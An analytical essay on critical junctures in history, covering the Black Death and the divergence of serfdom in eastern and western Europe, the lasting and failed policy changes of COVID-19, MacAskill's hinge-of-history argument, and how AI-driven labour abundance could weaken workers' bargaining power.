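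Rebellion also made enforcement more dangerous. In 1381 rebels from Essex and Kent, angry about a poll tax, serfdom and the labour laws, entered London and made the 14-year-old Richard II promise to end serfdom. He withdrew the promise after his men killed the rebels' leader, Wat Tyler. Parliament passed a stricter labour law in 1388, so Acemoglu and Robinson go too far when they write that nobody tried to enforce the statute after the revolt. But lords kept losing serfs, who bargained their way out of serfdom or fled, and by 1500 England had few left.

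### Why scarcity alone predicts nothing

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do no work cannot all exist together. Where land is plentiful, a free peasant can farm his own plot, so he won't work for a lord for less than he could earn there. That leaves the lord with nothing to live on unless he can stop peasants from leaving. On this reasoning, a shortage of labour should produce serfdom. Domar was thinking mainly of Russia, and he admitted that England after the Black Death did not fit.

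Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas, drew the opposite conclusion. They thought the shortage weakened serfdom because peasants could leave for vacant farms or town workshops, as VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* explains. Robert Brenner rejected both arguments in 1976 because land per worker had risen across Europe after 1350, yet serfdom had declined in the west and intensified in the east. He thought class power made the difference. Western villagers had long experience of resisting their lords together, whereas lords' agents had founded many of the eastern villages, whose settlers had weaker institutions of their own.

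Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky put the two economic effects into one model in 2011. A lord offers a worker terms, and can also pay for force, which makes it more dangerous to refuse. The worker accepts if

expected wage − cost of effort ≥ outside option − threatened harm

Labor scarcity raises the price of whatever the worker produces, so the lord gains more from extra effort and will pay for more force to get it. But scarcity also improves what the worker could get elsewhere (the outside option), because other employers are short of workers too. That makes hard work more expensive to obtain, so the lord settles for less of it and has less use for force. Whether coercion increases depends on which effect is larger.

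A much simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how similar places can diverge. Suppose a lord needs 4 bushels of grain a month to feed a serf, and must also spend something to stop the serf from leaving. Serfdom is profitable for the lord if these two costs total less than a free worker's wage.

| Situation | Free wage | Food for a serf | Cost of preventing escape | Lord's gain from serfdom |
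|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions before the plague | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| After the plague, with few places to run to | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| After the plague, with many places to run to | 10 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

The same rise in the free wage makes serfdom four times as profitable in one region and unprofitable in the other.

Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested the model in 2017 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, using records from 1757. Lords generally extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker, as Domar's model predicts. But all these villages were in one country with one set of serf laws, and their lords already controlled who could leave. The result is good evidence that labour scarcity strengthens serfdom under those conditions, but it provides little evidence about England in 1350, where lords had much less control over movement.

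### Sorting the older differences

If the result depended on how easily peasants could leave and how well lords could stop them, the explanation has to include whatever affected those two things before the plague. Many earlier conditions could qualify. In *Informative Regress* (2010), the political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons distinguish four kinds, so that researchers can tell which ones are worth tracing.

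**Descriptive context** describes the setting but does not help explain the outcome. **Background similarities** are conditions that all the cases share, so they cannot explain why the cases differ. A **rival hypothesis** is an earlier difference that could have produced the outcome even without the juncture. A **critical antecedent** affects the outcome only in combination with the juncture.

To separate the last two, one can ask what would have happened without the plague. This is how the main candidates might be classified:

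| Condition before 1347 | Likely kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plague would arrive by ship from the Black Sea | Descriptive context | It explains the route of the disease, not the fate of serfdom |
| Lords lived off peasants' rents and labour | Background similarity | This was so on both sides of the Elbe |
| Many English lords already took money instead of labour | Rival hypothesis | Labour services might have ended there without a plague |
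| The west had more and larger towns | Critical antecedent | Towns were most useful to runaways when they were short of workers |
| Eastern lords had compact estates and acted together | Critical antecedent | A joint ban on movement is worth most when labour is scarce |
| Some rulers were stronger than others | Unclear | A strong ruler could help either side |

Brenner doubted that towns mattered much, because they were too small to take in many runaways and their leading citizens often sided with the nobility. If he was right, the entry for towns belongs with the descriptive context. Lords' coordination fits the English evidence better. The statute failed largely because employers would not act together.

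The role of state power is harder to determine, because a strong ruler could apparently either preserve serfdom or end it. The English crown could send justices into the counties to enforce a wage freeze on the lords' behalf. French kings, in Brenner's account, protected peasants' holdings because they wanted to tax them. In Poland, a weak crown left the nobles free to make the rules. The strength of the state therefore can't explain these outcomes without an account of whose interests the ruler shared.

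Courts may also help explain the different outcomes. Broadstreet's *Property Rights, Serfdom, and Institutional Divergence* points out that systems for assigning and enforcing property rights, including local manorial courts, already existed under serfdom and later helped unfree tenants become free tenants fairly smoothly. In England, a peasant whose holding appeared on the manor court's roll had a claim to it that could outlast his serfdom.

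Eastern peasants were not clearly worse off than western peasants before the Black Death, which complicates Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation. Lords had attracted settlers to the lands beyond the Elbe by offering low fixed rents and secure tenure, and in the 1340s many of those settlers' descendants were freer than English serfs. However, they may have had less power than western peasants to defend their legal position.

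### Was it the same shock?

The comparison also assumes that the plague was about as severe in the east as in the west. The written records for Eastern Europe are too thin to settle this, so Adam Izdebski and colleagues used pollen in *Palaeoecological Data Indicates Land-Use Changes across Europe* (2022). When farmers abandon fields, less cereal pollen settles in nearby lakes and bogs. Samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries show that farming fell sharply in Scandinavia, France, south-western Germany, Greece and central Italy. It continued or even expanded in much of Central and Eastern Europe, as well as in Ireland and Iberia.

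Pollen is evidence of farming rather than deaths, and it could understate deaths if survivors kept the best fields in use. Still, the study seriously challenges the usual story. If the plague killed far fewer people in Poland than in France, eastern and western lords did not face the same labor shortage, and older institutions explain less of the difference in outcomes.

In *Pandemics and Political Development* (2021), Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler use recorded death rates in towns to estimate how heavily the Black Death struck each part of German-speaking Central Europe. They expected that where enough people died, labour would become too expensive for serfdom to survive, and villagers and townspeople would develop habits of self-government. They found that the areas hit hardest were more likely to adopt inclusive political institutions and later had more equal landholding. Those areas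 also gave the Nazi party a significantly smaller share of the vote in the elections of 1930 and July 1932.

That is a remarkable result for an epidemic almost 600 years earlier, but the long gap is a reason for caution. In his chapter in the volume introduced by Collier and Munck, David Waldner warns of "backdoor paths", in which one older factor causes both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Trade is an obvious example, because busy routes probably spread the plague, and they also supported the kind of town that elected its own council. Researchers can adjust for trade, rivers and distance, but only as far as they can measure them for the fourteenth century.

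A larger shock also does not always leave a larger legacy. In another chapter of the same volume, Sidney Tarrow compares the protests of 1968 in France, Italy and the United States. They were most explosive in France, where a conservative reaction undid most of the changes and few legacies remained.

The best way to test the role of older institutions would be to compare two places that lost a similar share of their people. Stuart Borsch attempted this in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005). Both countries lost much of their population, and he estimates that their economies were roughly the same size before the plague. By 1500 England's economy had fully recovered, while Egypt's farm output was still far below its old level.

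Borsch attributes the difference to landholding. An English lord usually had a lasting interest in particular manors and competed with his neighbours for tenants. Egypt's Mamluk rulers, a military elite, gave their officers the revenue of an estate for a limited time. The officers lived mostly in Cairo and dealt with the villages through a shared administration, so peasants had little chance to make them compete for labour. Egyptian farming also depended on canals and dykes that needed constant digging. Too few people were left to maintain them, so the irrigation system decayed and land went out of use.

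The second part of this explanation weakens the comparison. English fields did not need that kind of upkeep, so Egypt differed from England in its technology as well as its landlords. Borsch's account of falling wages is also in dispute, because Şevket Pamuk and Maya Shatzmiller (2014) found that the Black Death raised the wages of unskilled workers in Egypt, as it did in Europe. Borsch's study makes a good case that a deadly plague need not help the survivors for long, but a weaker case that landholding was the reason.

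Rémi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama reach a broader version of the same conclusion in their review, *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2022). They regard the plague as a shock that plausibly came from outside the European economy. It was highly disruptive at first. Wages and income per person rose, but the rise lasted only in some parts of Europe. They connect the plague with stronger states, a weaker Church and the end of serfdom in western Europe.

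### The long wait for the second serfdom

The eastern system, which historians call the "second serfdom", came long after the Black Death. Polish law began to restrict peasants' movement severely in 1496, and a 1520 statute required them to work one day a week unpaid. Hungary's diet, an assembly of nobles, had imposed the same requirement in 1514. Russia did not complete its ban on peasants leaving until 1649. By Acemoglu and Robinson's own figures, peasants in Mecklenburg, on the Baltic coast, owed only a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, but one day a week by 1550 and three by 1600.

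For several generations after the plague, many eastern lords tried to attract tenants with easier terms, much as western lords did, so the usual story probably does not fit eastern lords in 1400. Eastern peasants were still fairly free when labour was scarcest. They lost their freedom later, when lords turned to coercion as the shortage was easing. A related study of cities by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found that the average city regained its pre-plague population within two centuries.

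Something else must have happened in between. One possibility is that western towns began to buy large amounts of Baltic grain in the sixteenth century, which made forced labour on a lord's own fields more profitable. Brenner objected that a good market for grain might just as well have enriched independent peasants, so trade cannot explain why the lords won. Another possibility is that kings and princes who needed money and soldiers gave nobles more power over courts and villages, and the nobles used it in the sixteenth century. On this view, the plague may have contributed by emptying villages and reducing princes' income, but it was one cause among several.

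Capoccia and Kelemen's temporal leverage, the duration of an outcome divided by the duration of the juncture that produced it, shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the eastern juncture lasted 252 years, from 1348 to 1600. Its outcome then lasted 248 years in Hungary, which ended compulsory labour services in 1848. The leverage is just under 1, so by their formula the period was not a critical juncture. If the English juncture ran from 1348 to about 1450, its outcome has lasted more than five times as long as the juncture did.

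A shorter eastern juncture is much easier to defend. In the spring of 1514, the Church raised a peasant army in Hungary for a crusade against the Ottomans. Led by a soldier named György Dózsa, the army turned on the landlords instead and lost by the summer. In the autumn the diet punished the peasants by binding them to their lords and requiring a day of labour each week. Later diets relaxed the ban on moving for a time, but labour services kept rising. If those few months were the juncture, their effect lasted more than three centuries, but the shock was a failed crusade rather than the Black Death.

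### Did older conditions decide it, or did people?

Political scientists disagree about what a case like this shows. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that large historical studies often explain divergence by older conditions and say little about the decisions people made during the juncture. Slater and Simmons reply, in effect, that a focus on decisions doesn't explain why similar decisions have different results in different places. Dunning notes that Slater and Simmons are careful not to make contingency part of the definition of a critical juncture. In their view, critical antecedents make divergence likely but not certain.

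The difficulty with stressing antecedents is that there is always an earlier cause to look for. In his chapter for Collier and Munck, Robinson explains the different fortunes of North and Spanish America partly by the contrast between British constitutional monarchy and Spanish absolutism, which he then traces to the fall of the Western Roman Empire. People who stress choice have to say who did the choosing. Nobody chose the Black Death, and the later outcome came from thousands of separate bargains on manors, most of which made no difference beyond the village.

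Although nobody chose the plague, it is a plausible critical event for the end of English serfdom by the standard of *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*. The period that followed is a weaker candidate for a critical juncture in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, because it is hard to find people whose choices had much influence on the result. Edward III, the most powerful person in England, tried to stop wages from rising and failed.

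Luis Schenoni has proposed combining the two approaches. He thinks a juncture can be a fairly long period that is strongly influenced by older conditions but contains shorter, much less predictable events. His main example is war. In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), he argues that the threat of war in nineteenth-century Latin America let governments raise taxes and build armies, but that only the result of the fighting decided whether those changes would last. Victory kept in power the leaders who had built up the state, while defeat discredited them and brought in rivals who dismantled their work.

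Paraguay is his most striking case. When it went to war with Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in 1864, its government was more effective than Argentina's. It came close to forcing its enemies to surrender after the battle of Curupaití, according to Schenoni's 2024 book of the same title. It then lost the war, and by the end of the century Argentina's literacy rate was twice Paraguay's.

To test the idea more widely, Schenoni compares countries before and after their wars between 1865 and 1913, using railway mileage and government revenue to measure state strength. The method isolates the effect of defeat only if earlier strength did not determine who lost. Paraguay is a good example of a capable state that lost, but it was fighting three countries at once, including the Brazilian Empire, so its defeat may have been more likely than the story of Curupaití suggests.

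His proposal fits the Black Death reasonably well if we treat the century and a half after the plague as the structured period and look for decisive events within it. The English revolt of 1381 probably wasn't one of them. The rebels lost and serfdom disappeared anyway, so a different result at London might have changed little besides the timing. Hungary's peasants also lost, but their lords used the victory to bind them to the land. The outcomes differed because Hungarian nobles could act together through their diet, while English lords kept taking in one another's runaways. Slater and Simmons have this kind of interaction in mind.

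Catalonia may be the best evidence that choices affected the outcome, and it does not fit the division between east and west. Its lords responded to the shortage of labour after the plague by tightening serfdom, and for more than a century they largely succeeded. Peasants organised, petitioned the crown and fought two wars. In 1486 King Ferdinand II ruled that they could buy their way out of the worst obligations for a fixed sum. He needed peace and money, but he could have sided with the lords, as his predecessors sometimes had. His decision, made 138 years after the plague arrived, stands out in the history of the Black Death because a single person could substantially change the outcome.

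## COVID-19: a critical juncture announced while it was happening

Historians identified the junctures around abolition and the Black Death long after those periods had ended. Scholars and commentators were already calling COVID-19 a critical juncture within months of the first lockdowns, and enough time has passed to compare what they expected with what happened.

Many people who called COVID-19 a critical juncture while it was happening had no particular institution in mind. Francesco Pasetti's *The COVID juncture* (2020), written for CIDOB, a research institute in Barcelona, called the pandemic a "paradigmatic and yet exceptional" example of a critical juncture. It noted that a third of the world's population was in lockdown at the end of March 2020, and suggested that the pandemic might become the defining experience of "21st century global society". Duncan Green's *Covid-19 as a critical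 juncture* asked how the pandemic might change the world and how to turn the best responses to it into lasting politics. Nesta, a British innovation charity, was more cautious. It recalled that the 2008 financial crisis had also looked like a turning point, but the banks were too entrenched to disrupt, and it thought COVID-19 might go the same way.

It is hard to say whether Pasetti was right, because nobody can check whether "global society" took a different path. In *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), the economists José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis made a testable prediction that Americans would work about 20 per cent of full paid days at home after the pandemic, up from 5 per cent before it. Around the same time, many Democrats in Congress hoped that the larger child tax credit they had passed for one year would prove too popular to take away.

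### What lasted and what did not

The economists were right, and if anything too cautious. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that about 26 per cent of paid days were worked from home in July 2026. The share was under 5 per cent before the pandemic, according to HCAMag's *New study shows work from home is settling down*, and roughly 60 per cent during the lockdowns, according to Archie, a workplace-software company that summarises the same team's data.

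Barrero and colleagues' claim that the pandemic "permanently" increased working from home is premature. Among people with a four-year degree, working from home fell from 34.8 per cent in 2023 to 30.8 per cent in the first months of 2026. They also run their survey online, and acknowledge that it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology. But even a much lower figure would be several times the 2019 level.

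By contrast, Congress expanded the child tax credit for 2021 only. In March of that year it raised the credit from $2,000 to $3,000 a child, or $3,600 for children under six, and had half of it paid in monthly instalments from July to December. It also gave the full amount to parents who earned little or nothing, who had previously received only part of it or none.

The usual way to judge the effect is the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts taxes and government benefits as well as wages. By that measure, 12.6 per cent of American children were poor in 2019, according to Census Bureau data cited in Semler's *New Census Bureau data* (2025). The rate fell to 9.7 per cent in 2020 and 5.2 per cent in 2021, the lowest on record, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). It more than doubled in 2022. Children's HealthWatch's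 *Statement on 2024 Supplemental Poverty Measure Report* gives 13.7 per cent for 2023 and 13.4 per cent for 2024. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *New Child Poverty Data Reinforce the Powerful Impact of Economic Policies* (2021), updated in September 2026, describes the 2025 rate as nearly three times the 2021 low.

| | Before the pandemic | During it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid days worked from home | under 5% (2019) | about 60% (2020 lockdowns) | about 26% (July 2026) |
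| Children in poverty, supplemental measure | 12.6% (2019) | 5.2% (2021) | 13.4% (2024) |

The poverty figures predate a correction the Census Bureau made in August 2026, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports changes of at most 0.3 percentage points in the overall rates. A bigger problem is that the credit was not the only help families got in 2021. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021* also attributes that year's low to stimulus payments, unemployment benefits and food assistance, most of which ended too. ITEP, a tax research group that supports the credit, blames the rise in 2022 largely on the failure to renew it. That may be right, but the figures alone do not separate the effect of losing the credit from the effect of losing the other aid.

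### Why only one of them held

The pandemic opened both arrangements to change by making offices dangerous and making Congress willing to spend sums it would have refused in 2019. It was the permissive condition, in Soifer's terms, in both cases, so it cannot explain why the results differed.

Several things kept people working from home after offices reopened. By then, companies had bought the equipment and learned to run meetings online, and some employees had moved further away. An employer who ordered everyone back risked losing people to a competitor who didn't. Barrero and colleagues find that employees who can work from home still want about half a day a week more of it than they get, so the pressure on employers continues. Employees also have less reason to commute if half of their colleagues are at home.

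The expanded credit would expire unless Congress renewed it, whereas working from home would continue unless employers stopped it. The families who gained most from the credit were poor and scattered, and the monthly payments lasted only six months, probably too short a time for them to organise. The Census Bureau announced the record low in child poverty in September 2022, nine months after the payments had stopped.

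The arrangement that failed fits Capoccia and Kelemen's idea of a juncture better than the one that lasted. In December 2021 the Senate was split 50–50 and every Republican opposed the Democrats' bill to extend the credit, so Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a Democrat, decided the outcome when he announced that he would vote against it too. The bill would have kept the larger amounts for only one more year, but it would have made the full credit for the poorest families permanent, so late 2021 looks like a near miss for a lasting change. First Focus' *The Kid Angle* estimates that under the law Congress passed in 2025, which set the credit at $2,200, about 19 million children get only part of it or nothing because their parents earn too little.

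Nobody had that kind of power over working from home, because millions of employers and employees made separate decisions, like the drivers on Arthur's island. The increase may also have been coming anyway. Barrero and colleagues calculate that the pandemic increased working from home by as much as almost 40 years of earlier growth. If that growth would have continued, the pandemic brought the change forward by about four decades, a large effect but much smaller than a permanent one.

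It is also too early to call the change long-lasting relative to the length of the juncture, which is what temporal leverage measures. If the juncture ran from March 2020 to mid-2022, when employers' plans began to match what people did, it lasted a little over two years, and the result has lasted about four so far. That gives a leverage of about 1.8, compared with 144 for January 1933 in Germany.

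### Judging without hindsight

An observer in 2021 could easily have misjudged whether working from home and the tax credit would last. In February of that year David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, called working from home an aberration that the bank would correct as soon as possible. The tax credit put money into tens of millions of families' bank accounts that year. The outcomes depended on how each arrangement would continue, which anyone could have looked into at the time. The law set the credit's expiry date, and Barrero, Bloom and Davis made their prediction about working from home by asking people what their employers planned.

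Even careful observers tend to overrate the importance of their own times. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, attributes this partly to salience, since present events are vivid while past ones seem settled and future ones are unknown. He also suspects that people who want stronger action against some danger, himself included, are tempted to overstate how decisive the present is. His example of salience is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is weaker than it looks, because although the Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after it unified China in 221 BC, the idea of a single Chinese empire has lasted for more than two thousand years.

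People also forget crises that led to no lasting change, so announcements of a critical juncture seem more reliable than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 crises permanently change a given institution, and that commentators announce a juncture in 45 of those 50 but also in 285 of the other 950. Only 45 of their 330 announcements, or about 14 per cent, are correct, but someone who has forgotten the other 285 will think they all were.

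### The hinge of history

The same reasoning applies to the largest claim of this kind, that people alive now can affect the whole future more than almost anyone else ever will. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill's paper argues that this is quite unlikely.

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources then, instead of investing it for later. The definition is meant to help altruists decide when to spend. At a real return of 5 per cent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a patient altruist needs a good reason to spend it now. The definition also makes influence depend on knowledge. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed all of later history but had no way to know that, MacAskill calls the time pivotal but not influential. Critical junctures can be pivotal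 in this sense, as the adoption of Article 177 was.

MacAskill's first argument starts from how many people may yet live. If a billion people live in each century and the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, that makes 10,000 trillion people. Settling one in a thousand of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars on the same scale gives a trillion trillion. Before looking at any evidence, he says, you should treat yourself as a random member of that population. The chance of being among the million most influential people is then

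10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people it is one in a hundred million.

Evidence can raise a low starting probability. The Bayes factor measures the strength of that evidence by how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance, which has a factor of around 3. He doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction deserve much more weight than such a trial.

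He adds that the claim is "fishy". Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, yet we believe the order we see when someone deals the cards. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, someone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever should first suspect their own reasoning.

His second argument is that influence has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and accepted slavery, and would have done more good by leaving money to us. If knowledge keeps improving, we should probably leave money to later generations too.

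The main dispute is about the prior. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed a Jeffreys prior. In a simple version, a decisive event, such as extinction or lock-in, can happen only once and has an unknown chance of happening in each century. If it has not happened in *n* centuries, its chance of happening in the next is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). This chance does not depend on how many people are still to come.

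| Starting assumption | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A million people out of a trillion trillion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | about 10¹⁷ |
| A million people out of a hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Jeffreys prior, 3,000 centuries of human beings | 1 in 6,002 | about 670 |
| Jeffreys prior, 100 centuries of farming | 1 in 202 | about 22 |

The first two rows are about a person's rank and the others are about an event in the next century, so their claims are not quite the same. Still, the choice of prior makes far more difference than any argument about AI is likely to make.

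MacAskill objects that Ord's answer depends heavily on what one counts. Starting with the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago, gives 1 in 7, which is above 1 in 10. He also says that the method would have predicted that the most influential people had very likely lived already. In the simple version, someone using it at the origin of our species would have given about a 99 per cent chance that the decisive event would come within the first 3,000 centuries. And he sees no reason to treat "most influential" differently from "funniest". A fair reply to this last point is that extinction and lock-in prevent later people from being more influential, while a very funny person does not prevent a funnier one from being born later.

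One can also accept MacAskill's prior and still doubt his conclusion, because simple facts can justify a very large update. About a hundred billion people have been born so far. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the million most influential people are all among them. Then a random member of that group has a one-in-a-million chance of being among the most influential million. That is a trillion times higher than the prior, based only on the evidence that we live early. MacAskill agrees that living on a single planet calls for a major update. He also considers today's rapid growth the best argument against his view, since even 2 per cent a year could not continue for 10,000 years. But he notes that both facts may hold for centuries, so they are not evidence that our own lifetimes are more influential than the next few. Mogensen's *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) criticises both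 of MacAskill's arguments and finds important ambiguities in his definition of influence.

### One institution or all of history

A claim about a single institution starts from much better odds. Congress created the child tax credit in 1997 and changed it in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, so predicting another change within ten years requires little evidence. Predicting that the next change will last fifty years requires more, but far less than would be needed to raise the odds by a factor of 10 million. For most institutions, one can count past opportunities for change and see how many had lasting results.

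Claims about AI range between these extremes. The claim that decisions made this decade will shape the ownership of AI companies for thirty years can be judged much as Barrero, Bloom and Davis's claim can, by whether there is a mechanism to hold the result in place. The claim that the same decisions will settle humanity's values permanently is close to the hinge-of-history claim. It needs an answer to MacAskill's argument about the prior, as does MacAskill's own 2025 essay. As with slavery, good evidence for the thirty-year claim would not be enough to support the permanent one.

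## The loss of workers' bargaining power: the Black Death's labour shock in reverse

The Black Death made workers scarce, and in much of western Europe the survivors used their scarcity to get better terms. AI that can do people's jobs could have the opposite effect. A company that can add AI workers whenever it wants has less reason to pay people well, and a government funded by that company's taxes has less reason to listen to workers. People could lose the share of income and political influence they have because others need their work.

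In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in charge by voting or revolting. When a state taxes wages, it benefits from having skilled and healthy citizens, so it builds schools. Once AI does the work, the schools no longer pay for themselves. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that anyone with money would have a reason to employ them.

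Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar future but treats it as an unlikely worst case. He points out that even feudal lords depended on their peasants, because lords specialised in violence and couldn't grow their own food. With capable AI and robots, the rich might not need anyone else's labour.

### Why the rich shared power in the first place

Carvalho's political argument relies on Acemoglu and Robinson's (2000) *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, which argues that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century European elites to give the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

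A frightened elite could have paid the poor off, but the poor knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed. Suppose payments are worth 1 a year, and people value each year's payment 5 per cent less than the one before it. Permanent payments are then worth 20. If revolt is possible in only one year in ten, payments made only in those years are worth about 2.9, including this year's. People who expect to gain 10 from a revolt will refuse that offer, so the elite has to give them the vote, which lets them secure the full 20. But if revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the same offer is worth 16.2, which is enough to prevent a revolt, and the elite can keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

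The elite in this model pays nothing if revolt is never possible. Carvalho thinks AI could make revolt impossible, because a strike would no longer stop production and the authorities could use AI to suppress dissent.

However, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so their model explains why elites gave up power but does not predict that they would regain it. In an existing democracy, the model implies that voters would tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds.

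In the model, voters can collect only so much, because owners can move their property out of the market into untaxed production at home. The highest workable tax rate is (A − B) ÷ A, where A is what a unit of capital produces in the market and B is what it produces at home. If home production is half as productive, voters can take up to 50 per cent. If it is 90 per cent as productive, they can take only 10 per cent. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and clean its house without any sale for the state to tax. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the robots raise B, so the poor would still have the vote but could use it to raise much less in tax.

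The vote may also have spread because elites' values changed or because rival factions wanted new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these probably contributed, especially to votes for women. If so, the threat of revolution explains much less about how women, who are half of today's electorate, got the vote, and AI would not necessarily remove the other reasons for respecting their right to vote.

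### The wage after a plague and the wage with AI

A standard textbook function can describe both shocks:

output = F^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

F is the amount of land and capital, and L is the number of workers. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which is ⅔ × (F ÷ L)^(1/3). Workers as a group then receive two-thirds of output and owners receive one-third.

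Suppose plague kills 40 per cent of the workers and leaves land and capital unchanged. L falls from 1 to 0.6, which multiplies the survivors' wage by (1 ÷ 0.6)^(1/3), or 1.19. The owners' income falls by 29 per cent because total output has fallen.

Now suppose AI adds nine artificial workers for every person, and that they are perfect substitutes for people, so employers do not care which they hire. L rises to 10, and the wage falls to (1 ÷ 10)^(1/3), or 46%, of its previous level, although the economy produces 4.6 times as much.

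These results depend on three assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly.

**Capital grows.** High profits would give owners a reason to build more factories and power stations. If land and capital both grew tenfold, the wage would return to its old level, but land cannot grow that much. If only capital grows tenfold, and land accounts for a quarter of the owners' third of income, the wage settles at 83 per cent of its old level.

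**Some tasks still need people.** If only humans can do 30 per cent of the work, measured by its share of the wage bill, people move into those jobs and the wage rises by 26 per cent. This happens even if land and capital stay fixed, because the AI workers produce so much for people to work with. In this version of the model, wages rise if more than about 22 per cent of the work needs people, and fall otherwise.

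**AI labour costs something.** Employers will add AI workers only as long as each produces more than it costs. If one costs 80 per cent of the old human wage, they stop after adding slightly less than one per person, and the human wage also settles at 80 per cent of its old level. Adding nine per person is worthwhile only if the cost falls to 46 per cent of the old wage. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior employee's job for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 per cent. They also cite Matthew Barnett's point that wages could fall below what it costs people to stay alive, because AI has no such minimum cost.

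| Case | Wage | Total output | Human wages as share of output | Output lost if half of people strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either shock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67% | 37% |
| Plague kills 40% | 1.19 | 0.71 | 67% | 37% |
| AI adds nine workers per person | 0.46 | 4.64 | 7% | 3% |
| The same, and capital grows tenfold | 0.83 | 8.25 | 7% | 3% |
| AI adds nine per person, but 30% of work needs people | 1.26 | 4.19 | 20% | 13% |

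The last two columns reflect bargaining power better than the wage does. In the bottom row, workers earn more than before, but a strike by half of them does about a third as much damage. Wages could therefore stay high for some time while workers lose the means to defend them.

The table also shows that compensation would be cheap. In the third row, a tax of about 8 per cent on the owners' income would make up everything workers had lost. The difficulty would be political, because workers would have lost most of their ability to hurt owners who refused to pay.

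In these models, the greater danger of the reversal is that workers would be neglected. It would probably not bring back serfdom, because lords force people to work only when the work is worth having.

Drago and Laine cite modelling by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse by default. But in another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the share of tasks that need people falls sharply and then stops falling, and wages later recover. What happens to wages depends on how much work will still need people, which nobody knows.

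### Which countries might keep the gains widely shared

Drago and Laine compare the future with countries that live on oil or minerals. Their best comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 a person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt, much as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with advanced AI.

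Norway shares its oil money another way, through a national fund now worth over $300,000 a person. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Strong elections therefore look like a critical antecedent.

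The share of government revenue that comes from resources is a poor guide to how well off a country will be. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the moment when tax revenue starts to look like that of a resource state, with much more of it coming from AI companies. But by their own figures, Norway, one of the richest countries in the world, gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, while the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the poorest, gets about a third from mining.

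Four older conditions seem most likely to separate countries if AI makes labour abundant:

| Condition before the shock | How it could help | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Widely held capital | People receive part of the profits that replace wages | Poor households sell their shares, or never had any |
| A tax base that includes profits | Revenue survives a fall in wages | Companies move profits abroad |
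| Strong unions | Workers can bargain for ownership or legal rights while strikes still hurt | Strikes matter less as AI takes over more tasks |
| Strong elections | Voters can claim a share without threatening anyone | AI companies gain influence through money and control of services |

Unions are in a weaker position than voters or shareholders, because their power comes from the scarcity of labour, which AI would remove. Votes and shares do not depend on anyone needing their holder's work.

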